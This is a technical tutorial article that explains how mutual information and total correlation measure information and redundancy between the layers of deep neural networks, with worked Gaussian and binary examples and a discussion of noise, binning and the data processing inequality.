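# Measuring information between the layers of a deep network with mutual information and total correlation

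## Entropy, mutual information and total correlation in a layered network

A deep neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the layer before it produced and turns it into a new list, with one number (an activation) per unit. In the plainest design the k-th layer computes

Rₖ = σ(Wₖ Rₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where training sets the matrix Wₖ and the vector bₖ, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, that acts on every unit separately. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives a way to follow a signal through such a sequence without first deciding what any single unit stands for. Two of its quantities matter most here. Mutual information measures how much two vectors have in common, for example an image and the activations it causes in the fifth layer. Total correlation measures how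 much the units within one vector repeat one another.

Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960, in an IBM research journal, as an extension of mutual information to more than two variables. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, hypothesized that relays in the nervous system recode sensory messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the unused fraction of a channel's capacity, which is different from total correlation. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed describing each layer of a deep network by the information it retains about the input and about the target.

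### From a dataset to a chain of random vectors

A trained network of this kind is deterministic. Its weights are fixed, so the same image always produces the same activations. When an image is drawn at random from a dataset, the input X is a random vector, and so are the layer responses R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ, because each is a function of X. The dataset and the weights together determine the joint distribution of these vectors, so any measure of the information in a layer depends on the dataset as well as the network.

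In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) studied networks whose input was 12 binary values, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns, few enough to list in full. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2, and the target was a yes-or-no label. They treated each layer, rather than each neuron, as a single random variable.

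In a plain feedforward network each layer takes its input only from the layer before. Once Rₖ is known, the earlier layers add nothing to a prediction of Rₖ₊₁. A sequence with this property is a Markov chain, and the target Y stands at its head:

Y → X → R₁ → R₂ → … → Rₘ

Y comes before X in the chain, even though the network is supposed to predict Y, because the network receives only X when it runs. Any link between a layer and the correct label therefore has to pass through the input. *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (2025) notes that deterministic layers still form a Markov chain of random variables.

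### Entropy and divergence

The entropy of a discrete variable is the average surprise of its outcomes,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

The base of the logarithm sets the unit of entropy. Base two gives bits and the natural logarithm gives nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a uniform distribution over 4,096 patterns has an entropy of 12 bits, or about 8.3 nats.

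Activations are usually continuous, and for a continuous variable an integral over the probability density replaces the sum:

H(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

Differential entropy has a formula similar to that of discrete entropy, but its value depends on the scale of measurement because a density does. A Gaussian variable with standard deviation s has a differential entropy of ½ log(2πe s²), which is 2.05 bits for s = 1. Dividing the variable by ten lowers the entropy to −1.27 bits, although rescaling neither adds nor removes information. Negative values are therefore valid, and a single differential entropy means little on its own. For this reason, *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026), which applies these tools to solid materials, computes its entropies relative to a reference measure before comparing them.

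The way out is to compare two distributions on the same scale. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p is

D(p‖q) = E[log p(x)/q(x)],

with the average taken under p. It is the extra code length that a sender pays, per message, for using a code built for q when the messages really follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. Changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Mutual information and total correlation are both divergences of this type, and so both escape the trouble with differential entropy.

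### Two questions about one layer

Mutual information compares the joint distribution of two vectors with the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(X;R) = D( p(x,r) ‖ p(x)p(r) ) = H(X) − H(X|R) = H(X) + H(R) − H(X,R).

Here H(X|R) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after observing R, so mutual information is the uncertainty that the observation removes. It is symmetric in X and R, and it is zero only if they are independent. Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, interpret it as the code length saved by describing the two vectors together instead of separately.

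The mutual information I(R;Y) between a layer's representation R and a discrete label Y cannot exceed the label's entropy H(Y). *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski et al., 2023) gives the example of a task with 4,000 image classes, where no representation can carry more than log 4,000 ≈ 8.3 nats about the class. Mutual information between two continuous vectors has no such limit. It is infinite when their joint distribution has no density with respect to the product of their marginals, for example when one vector exactly determines the other.

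Total correlation applies the same comparison to the n units r₁, …, rₙ of a single vector R:

T(R) = H(r₁) + … + H(rₙ) − H(R) = D( p(r₁,…,rₙ) ‖ p(r₁)…p(rₙ) ).

The terms H(rᵢ) are the marginal entropies, each computed for one unit alone. Their sum counts shared information more than once, and subtracting the joint entropy H(R) leaves the excess, T. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the number of nats a sender saves by coding all the variables together instead of one at a time. If n units all copy one fair coin, the marginal entropies add up to n bits and the joint entropy is 1 bit, so T is n − 1 bits. The *Total Correlation* page in the documentation for dit, an information theory software package, also lists this value. T can be larger in wide layers than in narrow ones, so some papers divide it by the number of units and report bits per unit. Malo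 (2019) does this for arrays of 27 simulated visual sensors in *Spatio-Chromatic Information available from different Neural Layers via Gaussianization*.

For two units, the total correlation T is H(r₁) + H(r₂) − H(r₁,r₂), which is the mutual information I(r₁;r₂). With three or more units, T can also include dependence that is absent from every pair. For example, two units could record independent fair coin flips, and a third could be 1 only when exactly one coin shows heads. Any two of these units are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the marginal entropies sum to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so T is 1 bit.

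I(X;R) and T(R) measure different properties of a whole layer, and neither can replace the other. Suppose the input consists of four independent fair bits and the layer has four units.

| What the four units do | I with the input (bits) | T within the layer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each copies a different input bit | 4 | 0 |
| All copy the first input bit | 1 | 3 |
| Each tosses its own coin, ignoring the input | 0 | 0 |
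| All copy one coin toss, ignoring the input | 0 | 3 |

A layer can have zero total correlation whether it copies the input perfectly or outputs pure noise. *Shannon observables* (2025) likewise distinguishes how much information the layers retain from how that information is distributed across neurons. The distinction matters in practice because researchers often use a drop in total correlation as a proxy for transmitted information, but Malo found in a model of human vision that the two do not always change together.

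They do obey an exact identity. Join the input and the layer into one long vector [X,R], write out the total correlations in terms of entropies, and the marginal entropies cancel:

I(X;R) = T([X,R]) − T(X) − T(R).

The total correlation of the joined vector is the total correlation of X, plus that of R, plus the mutual information between X and R. A method for estimating total correlation can therefore be used to estimate mutual information.

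### Which transformations leave the numbers alone

Mutual information does not change when an invertible map acts on either vector. *Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, gives a short proof in its appendix. A smooth invertible map of X multiplies both the density p(x) and the joint density p(x,r) by the same Jacobian factor, which measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space at each point. This factor cancels in the ratio inside the logarithm, so the integral keeps its value. Czyż and colleagues prove a broader version for any continuous one-to-one map, even one that embeds the vector in a higher-dimensional space.

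Mutual information does not depend on whether a researcher records activations in volts, on a log scale or in a rotated coordinate system. This invariance is convenient, but it is also a limitation. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that two layers related by an invertible map count as equivalent even if their individual neurons encode entirely different features. Mutual information is therefore the same for a layer that shows the class of an image directly and one that scrambles it reversibly.

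Total correlation is much more sensitive to the choice of coordinates than mutual information is, but invertible maps that act on single units don't change it. *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (Laparra, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) uses this property throughout its method. If each rᵢ is replaced by an invertible function fᵢ(rᵢ), each marginal entropy changes by the average of log|fᵢ′| and the joint entropy changes by the sum of those averages, so the sum of the marginal entropies minus the joint entropy stays the same. Applying a hyperbolic tangent to every unit therefore leaves T at the value it had after the preceding matrix multiplication.

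The cancellation fails when a map mixes units rather than only reordering them. A rotation, for example, preserves volume and so leaves the joint entropy unchanged, but each new unit combines old ones and has its own marginal entropy. The rotation therefore generally changes T without changing I(X;R).

### Two Gaussian units with correlation 0.9

Take a layer of two units, both Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance, whose correlation is 0.9. Rowe and Day (2019), in *The Sampling Distribution of the Total Correlation for Multivariate Gaussian Random Variables*, state the general formula for Gaussian vectors: half the sum of the logarithms of the variances, minus half the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix. Here the variances are 1, so their logarithms vanish, and the determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Hence

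T = −½ log₂(1 − 0.81) = 1.20 bits,

which is 0.83 nats, or 0.60 bits per unit. It is also the mutual information between the two units.

Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives the new units u = (r₁ + r₂)/√2 and v = (r₂ − r₁)/√2. Their variances are 1.9 and 0.1, and their covariance is half the difference between the old variances, which is zero. Uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent, so T falls to zero.

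| | Original units | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variances | 1 and 1 | 1.9 and 0.1 |
| Correlation | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sum of marginal entropies (bits) | 2.047 + 2.047 = 4.094 | 2.510 + 0.386 = 2.896 |
| Joint entropy (bits) | 2.896 | 2.896 |
| Total correlation (bits) | 1.198 | 0 |

The joint entropy is the same in both columns, so all of the change comes from the sum of the marginal entropies, which no longer includes the common part twice. Because the rotation is invertible, u and v together hold exactly the same information about the input, or anything else, as r₁ and r₂ did.

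T is far from linear in the correlation. It is 0.21 bits at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.83 bits at 0.99, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

The figure of 1.20 bits for a correlation of 0.9 also depends on the variables being jointly Gaussian. Two fair coins that agree 95% of the time have the same correlation but share only 0.71 bits. Foster and Grassberger showed that the lower bound on mutual information for given covariances depends on the distributions of the individual variables, correcting an earlier claim by Kraskov and colleagues that the Gaussian value is always the minimum. Outside the Gaussian case, a rotation that removes correlation also does not usually remove all dependence.

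### The data processing inequality

An invertible step preserves mutual information. A step that merges different inputs can lose some, and no step can create it. That is the data processing inequality. For three successive members of a chain, X → R₁ → R₂, it takes two lines to prove. Split the information that R₁ and R₂ jointly hold about X in both possible orders:

I(X;R₁) + I(X;R₂|R₁) = I(X;R₂) + I(X;R₁|R₂).

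The bar means that the vector after it is already known. Since R₂ depends on X only through R₁, I(X;R₂|R₁) is zero. The last term, I(X;R₁|R₂), cannot be negative, so I(X;R₁) ≥ I(X;R₂). The difference is the information R₁ adds about the input when R₂ is already known.

Applied along a whole network, for inputs with a finite entropy, the inequality gives two descending sequences:

H(X) ≥ I(X;R₁) ≥ I(X;R₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Rₘ)

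I(X;Y) ≥ I(R₁;Y) ≥ I(R₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Rₘ;Y)

Later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer drops. Equality in the lower sequence holds only if a layer keeps all the information about the label in its input. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) adds that, at every layer, the information about the target Y is at most the information about the source X, because the layer receives all its information about Y through X. Total correlation follows no comparable rule, since a layer can raise it by duplicating a unit or lower it by decorrelating its units.

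The raw image comes first in both sequences, but the last hidden layer is a better basis for prediction than the image or the early layers. Tishby and Zaslavsky argue that the input contains more information about the target than any hidden layer does, but its representation is too complex to support good generalization from a finite sample.

The inequality also requires the layers to form a chain, with each layer computed only from the one before. If a connection skips a layer, the argument fails for that layer because the next one also receives input from an earlier layer. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in networks whose units output zero for any negative input. A layer's activations and the pattern of which units are switched on up to that layer are both functions of the input X. Beyond the first layer, neither generally determines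 the other, so the inequality does not rank them.

Even when the layers form a proper Markov chain, I(X;Rₖ) may not decrease with depth. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that in a deterministic network with strictly increasing nonlinearities and a finite dataset, different inputs almost always produce different activations at every depth. I(X;Rₖ) therefore equals H(X) in every hidden layer unless noise enters the layers.

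## How much a layer tells about the input, and why the answer depends on noise

The result that every hidden layer has mutual information H(X) with the input assumes a finite dataset. If the input is continuous, its mutual information with a deterministic layer is generally infinite at every depth. Neither value depends on what the network has learned. To get a finite value that varies between layers, a researcher has to add noise or rounding, and the value then depends on how they do it.

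### Why the information is infinite

If the input completely determines a unit's response, and that response is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across random inputs, then recording it to one binary digit gives 1 bit of information about the input. Recording it to ten binary digits gives 10 bits. The response is a real number and can be recorded to any number of digits, so the amount of information has no upper limit.

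Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the same happens in whole networks. Their proof rests on the information dimension of a vector, which is roughly the number of bits gained each time the precision of the record doubles. A vector with a density over n coordinates has dimension n, and a variable with finitely many values has dimension 0. The argument runs as follows:

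1. The input has a continuous density on a bounded region, so its dimension equals its number of coordinates.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix cannot bring the dimension below the number of units in the old or the new layer, unless it was already lower. This holds for almost every matrix; the exceptions, such as a matrix of zeros, have probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution.
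3. The activation function preserves the dimension. For this it must either have a continuous, strictly positive slope, like the hyperbolic tangent, or stretch and shrink distances only by bounded factors, like the leaky ReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero.
4. The dimension of any layer is therefore at least the width of the narrowest layer so far, counting the input, and so at least 1.
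5. The network is deterministic. Given the input, the response is a single point, with dimension 0.
6. The input therefore removes an uncertainty that grows without limit as the record becomes more precise, and I(X;R) is infinite.

The first four steps of the proof use the correlation dimension, which is closely related to the information dimension and never exceeds it. The theorem also covers layers wider than the input. Their responses lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no density, so the shorter argument that H(R) is finite while H(R|X) is minus infinity does not work for them.

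Even a layer of three units holds infinite information about a continuous image of 784 pixels if the network is deterministic. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that such a network can encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, and calls the resulting mutual information vacuous.

### When a premise fails

An ordinary ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, which breaks the third step. Amjad and Geiger give an example with one input variable and two ReLU units, whose combined output is flat, then rises, then is flat again. Suppose the inputs fall in separate intervals. If the rising part lies in a gap between intervals, the output takes only two values and carries at most 1 bit of information about the input. If the rising part overlaps an interval, the information is infinite. A small change in a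 bias can therefore switch the information between finite and infinite. Units that output only 0 or 1 carry at most 1 bit each.

With a finite dataset, the information a layer carries about the input equals H(X), the entropy of the input, as long as every example produces a different response. If the examples are equally likely, H(X) is log₂ of their number, which gives 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used and 13.3 bits for 10,000 images. Doubling the number of examples adds 1 bit, while changing the network changes the value only if two examples start or stop producing exactly the same response.

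Strictly speaking, digital images are discrete too, so a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image with 256 levels has an entropy of at most 6,272 bits. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, still considers a continuous distribution the appropriate model for such inputs.

Amjad and Geiger conclude that nobody should estimate I(X;R) from samples when the true value is infinite. The estimate would reflect the estimator and the dataset more than the network.

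### Noise in the measurement, noise in the network and discrete activations

One remedy is to add noise N to the recorded responses, so that R = f(X) + N, where f is the function that the layers compute. The information then measures how well an observer with an imprecise instrument could use this layer's responses to tell inputs apart. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such noise is used only to quantify the information and never enters the network.

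With a finite dataset and Gaussian noise, the density of R is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centered on each example's clean response. As Geiger explains, if the bumps lie far apart, the mutual information between the input and R is the logarithm of the number of examples. If they merge into equally large clusters, it is about the logarithm of the number of clusters, and if they all coincide, it is zero. The result depends on how far apart the responses are relative to the noise, so halving every response has the same effect as doubling the standard deviation of the noise.

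Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, both during and after training, and estimated how much information about the input remained. Because the noise changes the network, they compared it with a noiseless one. Without noise, their classifiers of handwritten digits averaged 50 errors on 10,000 images. They averaged 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. At the lower noise levels, the internal representations also stayed similar to those of the noiseless network. Goldfeld and colleagues sometimes used more noise than was best for performance, because less noise makes the information harder to estimate.

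Networks with discrete activations need no added noise. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. The next layer receives exactly these values, so I(X;R) = H(R) is finite and is a property of the network itself. With 10,000 test images, however, it can be estimated reliably only for layers of up to about ten units.

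Amjad and Geiger also consider applying the classifier's decision rule, such as picking the output unit with the highest value. The mutual information is then at most the logarithm of the number of classes, but it measures only the information in the final decision.

### Binning measures clustering

Most early studies rounded the activations only for the measurement, a method called binning. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and used only the interval that each activation fell into. The network itself ran on the unrounded values. The binned response B is still a function of the input, so H(B|X) is zero and

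I(X;B) = H(B).

The bins divide the space of responses into a grid, and H(B) depends only on how the examples are spread over its cells. H(B) is highest when every example is in its own cell and falls when examples share cells.

Geiger illustrates this by varying the bin size while keeping the responses fixed, using 512 examples in four equally large classes that each form a cluster. Bins that separate the clusters but not the points within them give an estimate of 2 bits. Very coarse bins give an estimate near 0, and with very fine bins the estimate approaches the true information of log₂ 512, or 9 bits.

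Goldfeld and colleagues show how clustering lowers the measured information in a single noisy tanh unit. The unit has four possible inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. All four responses coincide when the weight starts at zero. As the weight grows, they spread out, and then the three from the first class crowd together near −1, where the tanh curve is almost flat. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the information rises and then falls as these three responses merge. If the inputs are equally likely, 0.81 bits remain once the three have merged completely, which is the entropy of a three-to-one split. With much more noise, the three are indistinguishable at every weight, and the information only rises. Without noise, the information is the full 2 bits at every nonzero weight.

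In larger networks, Goldfeld and colleagues found that the entropy of the binned layer rose and fell with the information in the noisy layer, although the values differed. They concluded that the earlier studies had tracked clustering rather than a loss of information. Geiger adds that the binned entropy also falls if all the responses contract towards one point while the bins stay fixed, because more of them then share a bin.

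Binned values also depend on the width of the layer. With 30 bins per unit, a layer of two units has 900 cells, so its value can be at most 9.8 bits whatever its weights are, which is less than the 12 bits in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's input. A layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ cells even with two bins per unit, so nearly every example gets its own cell. Goldfeld and colleagues used two bins per unit and measured close to 13.3 bits in every layer of their digit classifier throughout training. But the distances between responses showed that the later layers separated the classes, and the binned entropy of most single units in the third layer fell. A constant value for a wide layer is therefore no evidence against clustering.

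### The identity linking information, total correlation and noise

If the noise is additive and independent of the input, the information splits into three parts. Start from

I(X;R) = H(R) − H(R|X).

Given X, the clean response f(X) is a constant, and only the noise is uncertain. Adding a constant does not change a differential entropy, so H(R|X) = H(N). By the definition of total correlation, H(R) is the sum of the marginal entropies minus T(R). Hence

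I(X;R) = [H(r₁) + … + H(rₙ)] − T(R) − H(N).

Malo derives this identity for an array of noisy sensors. Its marginal entropies and T(R) are those of the noisy responses, not the clean ones. If the clean response has a density with finite entropy, H(N) falls to minus infinity as the noise vanishes, and I(X;R) grows without limit. This agrees with the result for deterministic layers.

The identity is easier to interpret when the noise is also independent across units. Then H(N) is the sum of the individual noise entropies H(nᵢ), and H(rᵢ) − H(nᵢ) is the information that unit i alone carries about the input. Adding these amounts and subtracting the total correlation, to remove what the units repeat, gives the layer's information about the input.

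### Two correlated units with noise

Take again the two Gaussian units with unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, and add independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 to each. A noisy unit has a variance of 1.01, which is 101 times the variance of the noise, so alone it carries ½ log₂ 101 = 3.33 bits. The noise lowers the correlation to 0.9/1.01 = 0.891 and the total correlation from 1.20 to 1.14 bits. The layer therefore transmits

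I = 6.66 − 1.14 = 5.52 bits.

Rotating the clean responses by 45 degrees gives independent units with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. With the same noise added, the units carry 3.79 and 1.73 bits, which again total 5.52. The total stays the same because rotation doesn't change the covariance of independent noise with equal variance.

The result is different if the noise is 1% of each rotated unit's own variance, which makes the noise variances 0.019 and 0.001. Each unit again carries 3.33 bits and there is no total correlation to subtract, so the information is 6.66 bits.

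| | Original units | Rotated, same noise | Rotated, noise at 1% of each variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variances | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.019 and 0.001 |
| Information in each unit alone (bits) | 3.33 and 3.33 | 3.79 and 1.73 | 3.33 and 3.33 |
| Total correlation (bits) | 1.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Information in the layer (bits) | 5.52 | 5.52 | 6.66 |

The extra 1.14 bits come from assuming much less noise in the weaker of the two rotated units, not from any information the rotation recovered about the input. This is easy to miss because the noise in the original units was also 1% of their variance. A researcher who gives every layer the same signal-to-noise ratio is comparing the first column with the third. For Gaussian units under that rule, each unit taken separately always carries the same amount of information, so the layer's information rises by exactly as much as its total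 correlation falls. Deeper layers with less redundant units therefore appear more informative.

Keeping the absolute noise fixed also has a drawback, because amplifying the signal is enough to raise the information. If the responses of both original units grow tenfold while the noise variance stays at 0.01, the information rises from 5.52 to 12.09 bits. A fixed signal-to-noise ratio avoids this. Malo chose it for a model of human vision, with noise at 5% of the signal's amplitude, and presented the comparison as a design question about which representation would capture the most information if the sensors could not exceed a given signal-to-noise ratio.

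### Noise at one layer or at every layer

A rise from 5.52 to 6.66 bits may look like a violation of the data processing inequality. It isn't, because the rotation acted on the clean responses and not on the noisy ones. With noise only at the measured layer, the two responses are

R₁ = f₁(X) + N₁ and R₂ = f₂(f₁(X)) + N₂.

R₂ does not depend on N₁, so it can preserve detail that the noise hides in R₁. X → R₁ → R₂ is not a Markov chain, and the inequality does not rank the two layers. If the noise instead accumulates, they are

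R₁ = f₁(X) + N₁ and R₂ = f₂(R₁) + N₂.

Now the second layer receives only the noisy response of the first, the three vectors form a chain, and I(X;R₂) cannot exceed I(X;R₁).

In the two-unit example, suppose the first layer adds noise of variance 0.01 to each unit, and the rotated layer then adds its own noise of 0.019 and 0.001. The total noise variances are 0.029 and 0.011, and the information is

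½ log₂(1 + 1.9/0.029) + ½ log₂(1 + 0.1/0.011) = 4.70 bits.

With the same rotation and the same noise added at each layer, the measured information rises from 5.52 to 6.66 bits under one convention and falls to 4.70 bits under the other. Malo therefore warns against using the data processing inequality to interpret his results.

Binned estimates can also violate the inequality. The next layer receives the unrounded activations, so two inputs that share a cell in one layer can land in different cells in the next. Geiger reports a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units in which the binned estimate was higher for the fourth hidden layer than for the third throughout training. He attributes this to the third layer having fewer units and so fewer cells.

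When noise accumulates from layer to layer, or when the network itself computes with discrete activations, the true mutual information with the input cannot rise along the chain of layers. If an estimate clearly rises in these cases, either the estimator is wrong or the layers do not form a chain. Goldfeld and colleagues designed their noisy networks so that noise accumulates, but estimating the mutual information then takes more computation. Beyond the first layer, the earlier noise has passed through nonlinear functions, so H(R|X) is not the entropy of a known noise distribution and can differ from one input to the next. They therefore ran each input through the network many times with fresh noise, estimated the entropy of its responses, and averaged over the inputs.

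## Redundancy among the units of a layer and how each layer changes it

I(X;R) is usually infinite when the input is continuous and the network is deterministic. Total correlation, T(R), is finite whenever the units have a joint density and finite entropies, so researchers can track it from layer to layer without adding noise. The change in T has an exact formula when a layer is invertible and differentiable.

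### The change across one layer

Suppose a layer turns the response R into R′ = f(R), with the same number of units. Its Jacobian J(r) is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and |det J(r)| is the factor by which the layer stretches a small volume around r. Stretching dilutes the probability density by the same factor:

p′(r′) = p(r) / |det J(r)|.

Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the data gives H(R′) = H(R) + E[log|det J(R)|]. Since T is the sum of the marginal entropies minus the joint entropy, it follows that

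T(R) − T(R′) = ΣH(rᵢ) − ΣH(r′ᵢ) + E[log|det J(R)|].

The left side is the redundancy reduction, which is positive if the layer's output is less redundant than its input. The joint entropies drop out, so the right side contains only the entropies of single units, which are easy to estimate, and a determinant that follows from the network's equations. Malo uses the formula to check estimates of T that rely on samples alone.

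The total reduction in redundancy over a cascade R → R′ → R″ is the sum of the reductions at each step. In this sum, the marginal entropies of R′ appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel. The Jacobian of the whole cascade is the product of the two steps' Jacobians, so the logarithms of their determinants add.

### Nonlinearities, rotations and other matrices

By the formula, applying a strictly increasing function to each unit separately leaves T unchanged. A rotation has a determinant of 1, so the last term is zero and T falls by the same amount as the sum of the marginal entropies. The Gaussianization method RBIG relies on this.

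An invertible matrix W has the same Jacobian everywhere, so the last term is the constant log|det W|. *Visual Information flow in Wilson-Cowan networks* (2019) notes that some studies consider only linear transforms for this reason. For example, if two independent Gaussian units have unit variance and the layer computes r′₁ = r₁ + r₂ and r′₂ = r₂, the determinant is 1. The variance of the first unit doubles, which raises its entropy by half a bit, so T rises from 0 to 0.5 bits. If the layer also multiplies both outputs by ten, the marginal entropies rise by a further 6.64 bits in total, but log₂|det W| rises by the same amount, so T stays at 0.5 bits.

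For a standard layer R′ = σ(WR + b) with an invertible W and a strictly increasing σ, the bias and the nonlinearity drop out:

T(R) − T(R′) = ΣH(rᵢ) − ΣH((WR)ᵢ) + log|det W|.

The nonlinearity still affects how much the next matrix can reduce T. The exponentials of two Gaussian units with correlation 0.9 have a T of 1.20 bits, the same as the Gaussian units themselves. Rotating the exponentials by 45 degrees gives outputs that are uncorrelated but still dependent, because the exponentials are positive and so their difference can never be larger than their sum. If a layer takes logarithms first, T remains 1.20 bits, and the same rotation then reduces it to zero. Malo observed something similar in a model of human vision, where the nonlinear stages hardly changed T but seemed to help later linear stages reduce it.

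### Layers that change width

Many layers have different numbers of inputs and outputs, so their Jacobians are rectangular and have no determinant. For these layers, Laparra and colleagues give a version of the formula whose last term is ½E[log det(JᵀJ)], which equals the original term when the Jacobian J is square. With n inputs and m outputs, JᵀJ is an n by n matrix of rank at most m. If the layer narrows (m < n), the determinant is zero at every input and its logarithm is minus infinity.

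The formula is therefore wrong for narrowing layers. If a layer receives two independent units and passes on only the first, T is zero before and after, but the formula gives a change of minus infinity. Replacing JᵀJ with the smaller matrix JJᵀ does not fix this, because its determinant is 1 here and the formula then gives a reduction in T equal to the entropy of the dropped unit. The missing term is the entropy that the layer discards, which depends on the data as well as the Jacobian.

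For widening layers, the determinant is generally not zero, but the formula still doesn't give T. Suppose a layer outputs a Gaussian unit of variance 1 twice, the second time multiplied by s. Each output determines the other, so T is infinite for any s other than zero. The formula gives 1.55 bits for s = 1 and −1.28 bits for s = 0.1, although T can't be negative and doesn't depend on the scale of a unit. The rectangular version therefore works for neither narrowing nor widening layers. This doesn't affect the RBIG estimates of T, because every step of RBIG keeps the number of units the same.

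The change in T across a narrowing layer with a full-rank matrix can be calculated correctly by adding spare outputs S until the layer is invertible, applying the square formula, and then dropping S. Dropping S lowers T by a further T(S) + I(S;R′). Both terms can involve many units at once, so estimating T before and after the layer and subtracting is usually simpler.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, give a related result that builds T up one unit at a time:

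T(R) = I(r₂;r₁) + I(r₃;r₁,r₂) + … + I(rₙ;r₁,…,rₙ₋₁).

The order of the units is arbitrary, so deleting any unit lowers T by exactly the information it shares with all the others, and can never raise T.

### ReLU units

The Jacobian formula fails for ReLU units even at constant width. When an input switches a unit off, that unit's row of J is zero, so the determinant is zero. The unit's output also equals zero with positive probability, so it has no density and its differential entropy is minus infinity. The formula then subtracts one infinite term from another, and the result is undefined.

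T remains well defined even when the individual entropies are not finite, because it is a divergence between two distributions. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, define it in a general form that covers distributions with both a point mass at zero and a continuous part. They also prove that applying a function to each unit separately cannot raise T, even if the function is not invertible. A ReLU therefore either preserves T or lowers it. For example, if two units both copy a number drawn uniformly from −2, −1, 1 and 2, T is 2 bits. The ReLU maps both negative values to zero, which lowers T to 1.5 bits.

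For two Gaussian units with mean zero and correlation 0.9, the total correlation T after the ReLU lies between 0.41 and 1.20 bits. The upper limit is the value of T before the ReLU. The lower limit is the value of T for the on-off pattern alone, which can be computed from each unit's ReLU output separately.

### The efficient-coding argument

Barlow's proposal that sensory relays reduce redundancy is the origin of the efficient coding hypothesis. *Visual Information flow in Wilson-Cowan networks* puts it in a strong form: the response transmits the most information about the stimulus if its components are statistically independent. The argument rests on the identity for additive noise,

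I(X;R) = ΣH(rᵢ) − T(R) − H(N),

where R is the noisy response. If the sum of the marginal entropies and the noise entropy H(N) both stay constant, every bit of T that a layer removes becomes a bit of transmitted information.

Malo gives a reason for each premise. The sensors have intrinsic noise that the system cannot reduce, so H(N) is fixed. Energy limits prevent the system from raising the marginal entropies indefinitely by amplifying its responses. Once the units are independent, functions applied to each unit separately can still raise its marginal entropy to the maximum its energy allows, without increasing T.

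In practice, the marginal entropies often change with T. For example, rotating the two correlated Gaussian units under unchanged noise removed 1.14 bits of T but added no information, because the sum of the marginal entropies fell by the same amount. The information can also change when T hardly does. In Malo's vision model, the nonlinear stages barely reduced T but accounted for about 28% of the gain in transmitted information.

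The noise entropy can change too, for example if the noise grows with the signal or accumulates over layers. Only the difference ΣH(rᵢ) − H(N) has to stay constant, as it does for Gaussian units with independent noise and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio.

Correlated noise requires another correction. The noise entropy is then the sum of the individual noise entropies minus T(N), so

I(X;R) = Σ[H(rᵢ) − H(nᵢ)] − T(R) + T(N).

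Part of the dependence in R may come from the noise, and removing all of T(R) is no longer clearly the right goal. Rodríguez, Giménez and Malo (2026) point out in *Information in a recurrent Retina-V1 network with realistic noise, feedback and nonlinearities* that most work on early vision based on maximizing information left out sensor noise. Without noise, the identity cannot be used to rank two layers.

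Even when both premises hold, the argument concerns information about the whole input. A task may need only part of it. Suppose the input is three independent fair bits and the layer has three units, each of which reports its bit wrongly 10% of the time:

| What the three noisy units copy | T (bits) | Information about the input (bits) | Information about the first bit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different bit each | 0 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
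| The first bit, all three | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Independent units transmit more information in total, but the redundant layer is better if the task depends only on the first bit, for the same reason that repetition codes work.

Bi and colleagues argue that learning systems do best at an intermediate level of redundancy. If the sum of the marginal entropies is fixed, too much redundancy reduces the capacity for information, while too little reduces robustness because there is no backup when noise corrupts a unit. Both effects are real, but the proof of an intermediate optimum doesn't work. The lemmas use the capacity effect to bound the error from below and the robustness effect to bound it from above, but the theorem assumes that capacity gives the upper bound and robustness the lower.

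### Redundancy and synergy

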